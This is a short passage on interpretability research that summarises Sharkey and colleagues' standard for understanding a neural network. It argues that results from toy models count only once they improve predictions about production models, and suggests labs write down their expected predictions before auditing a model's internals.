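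Other parts of the review count against relying on small models alone. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a toy result contributes to understanding a production model only once it improves a prediction about that model. They also consider the theory behind current decomposition methods weak and list work on a broader range of models as an open problem. A laboratory could apply their standard to its own audits by writing down, before it examines a model's internals, how it expects the model to behave if a toy-derived account is right and if it is wrong.
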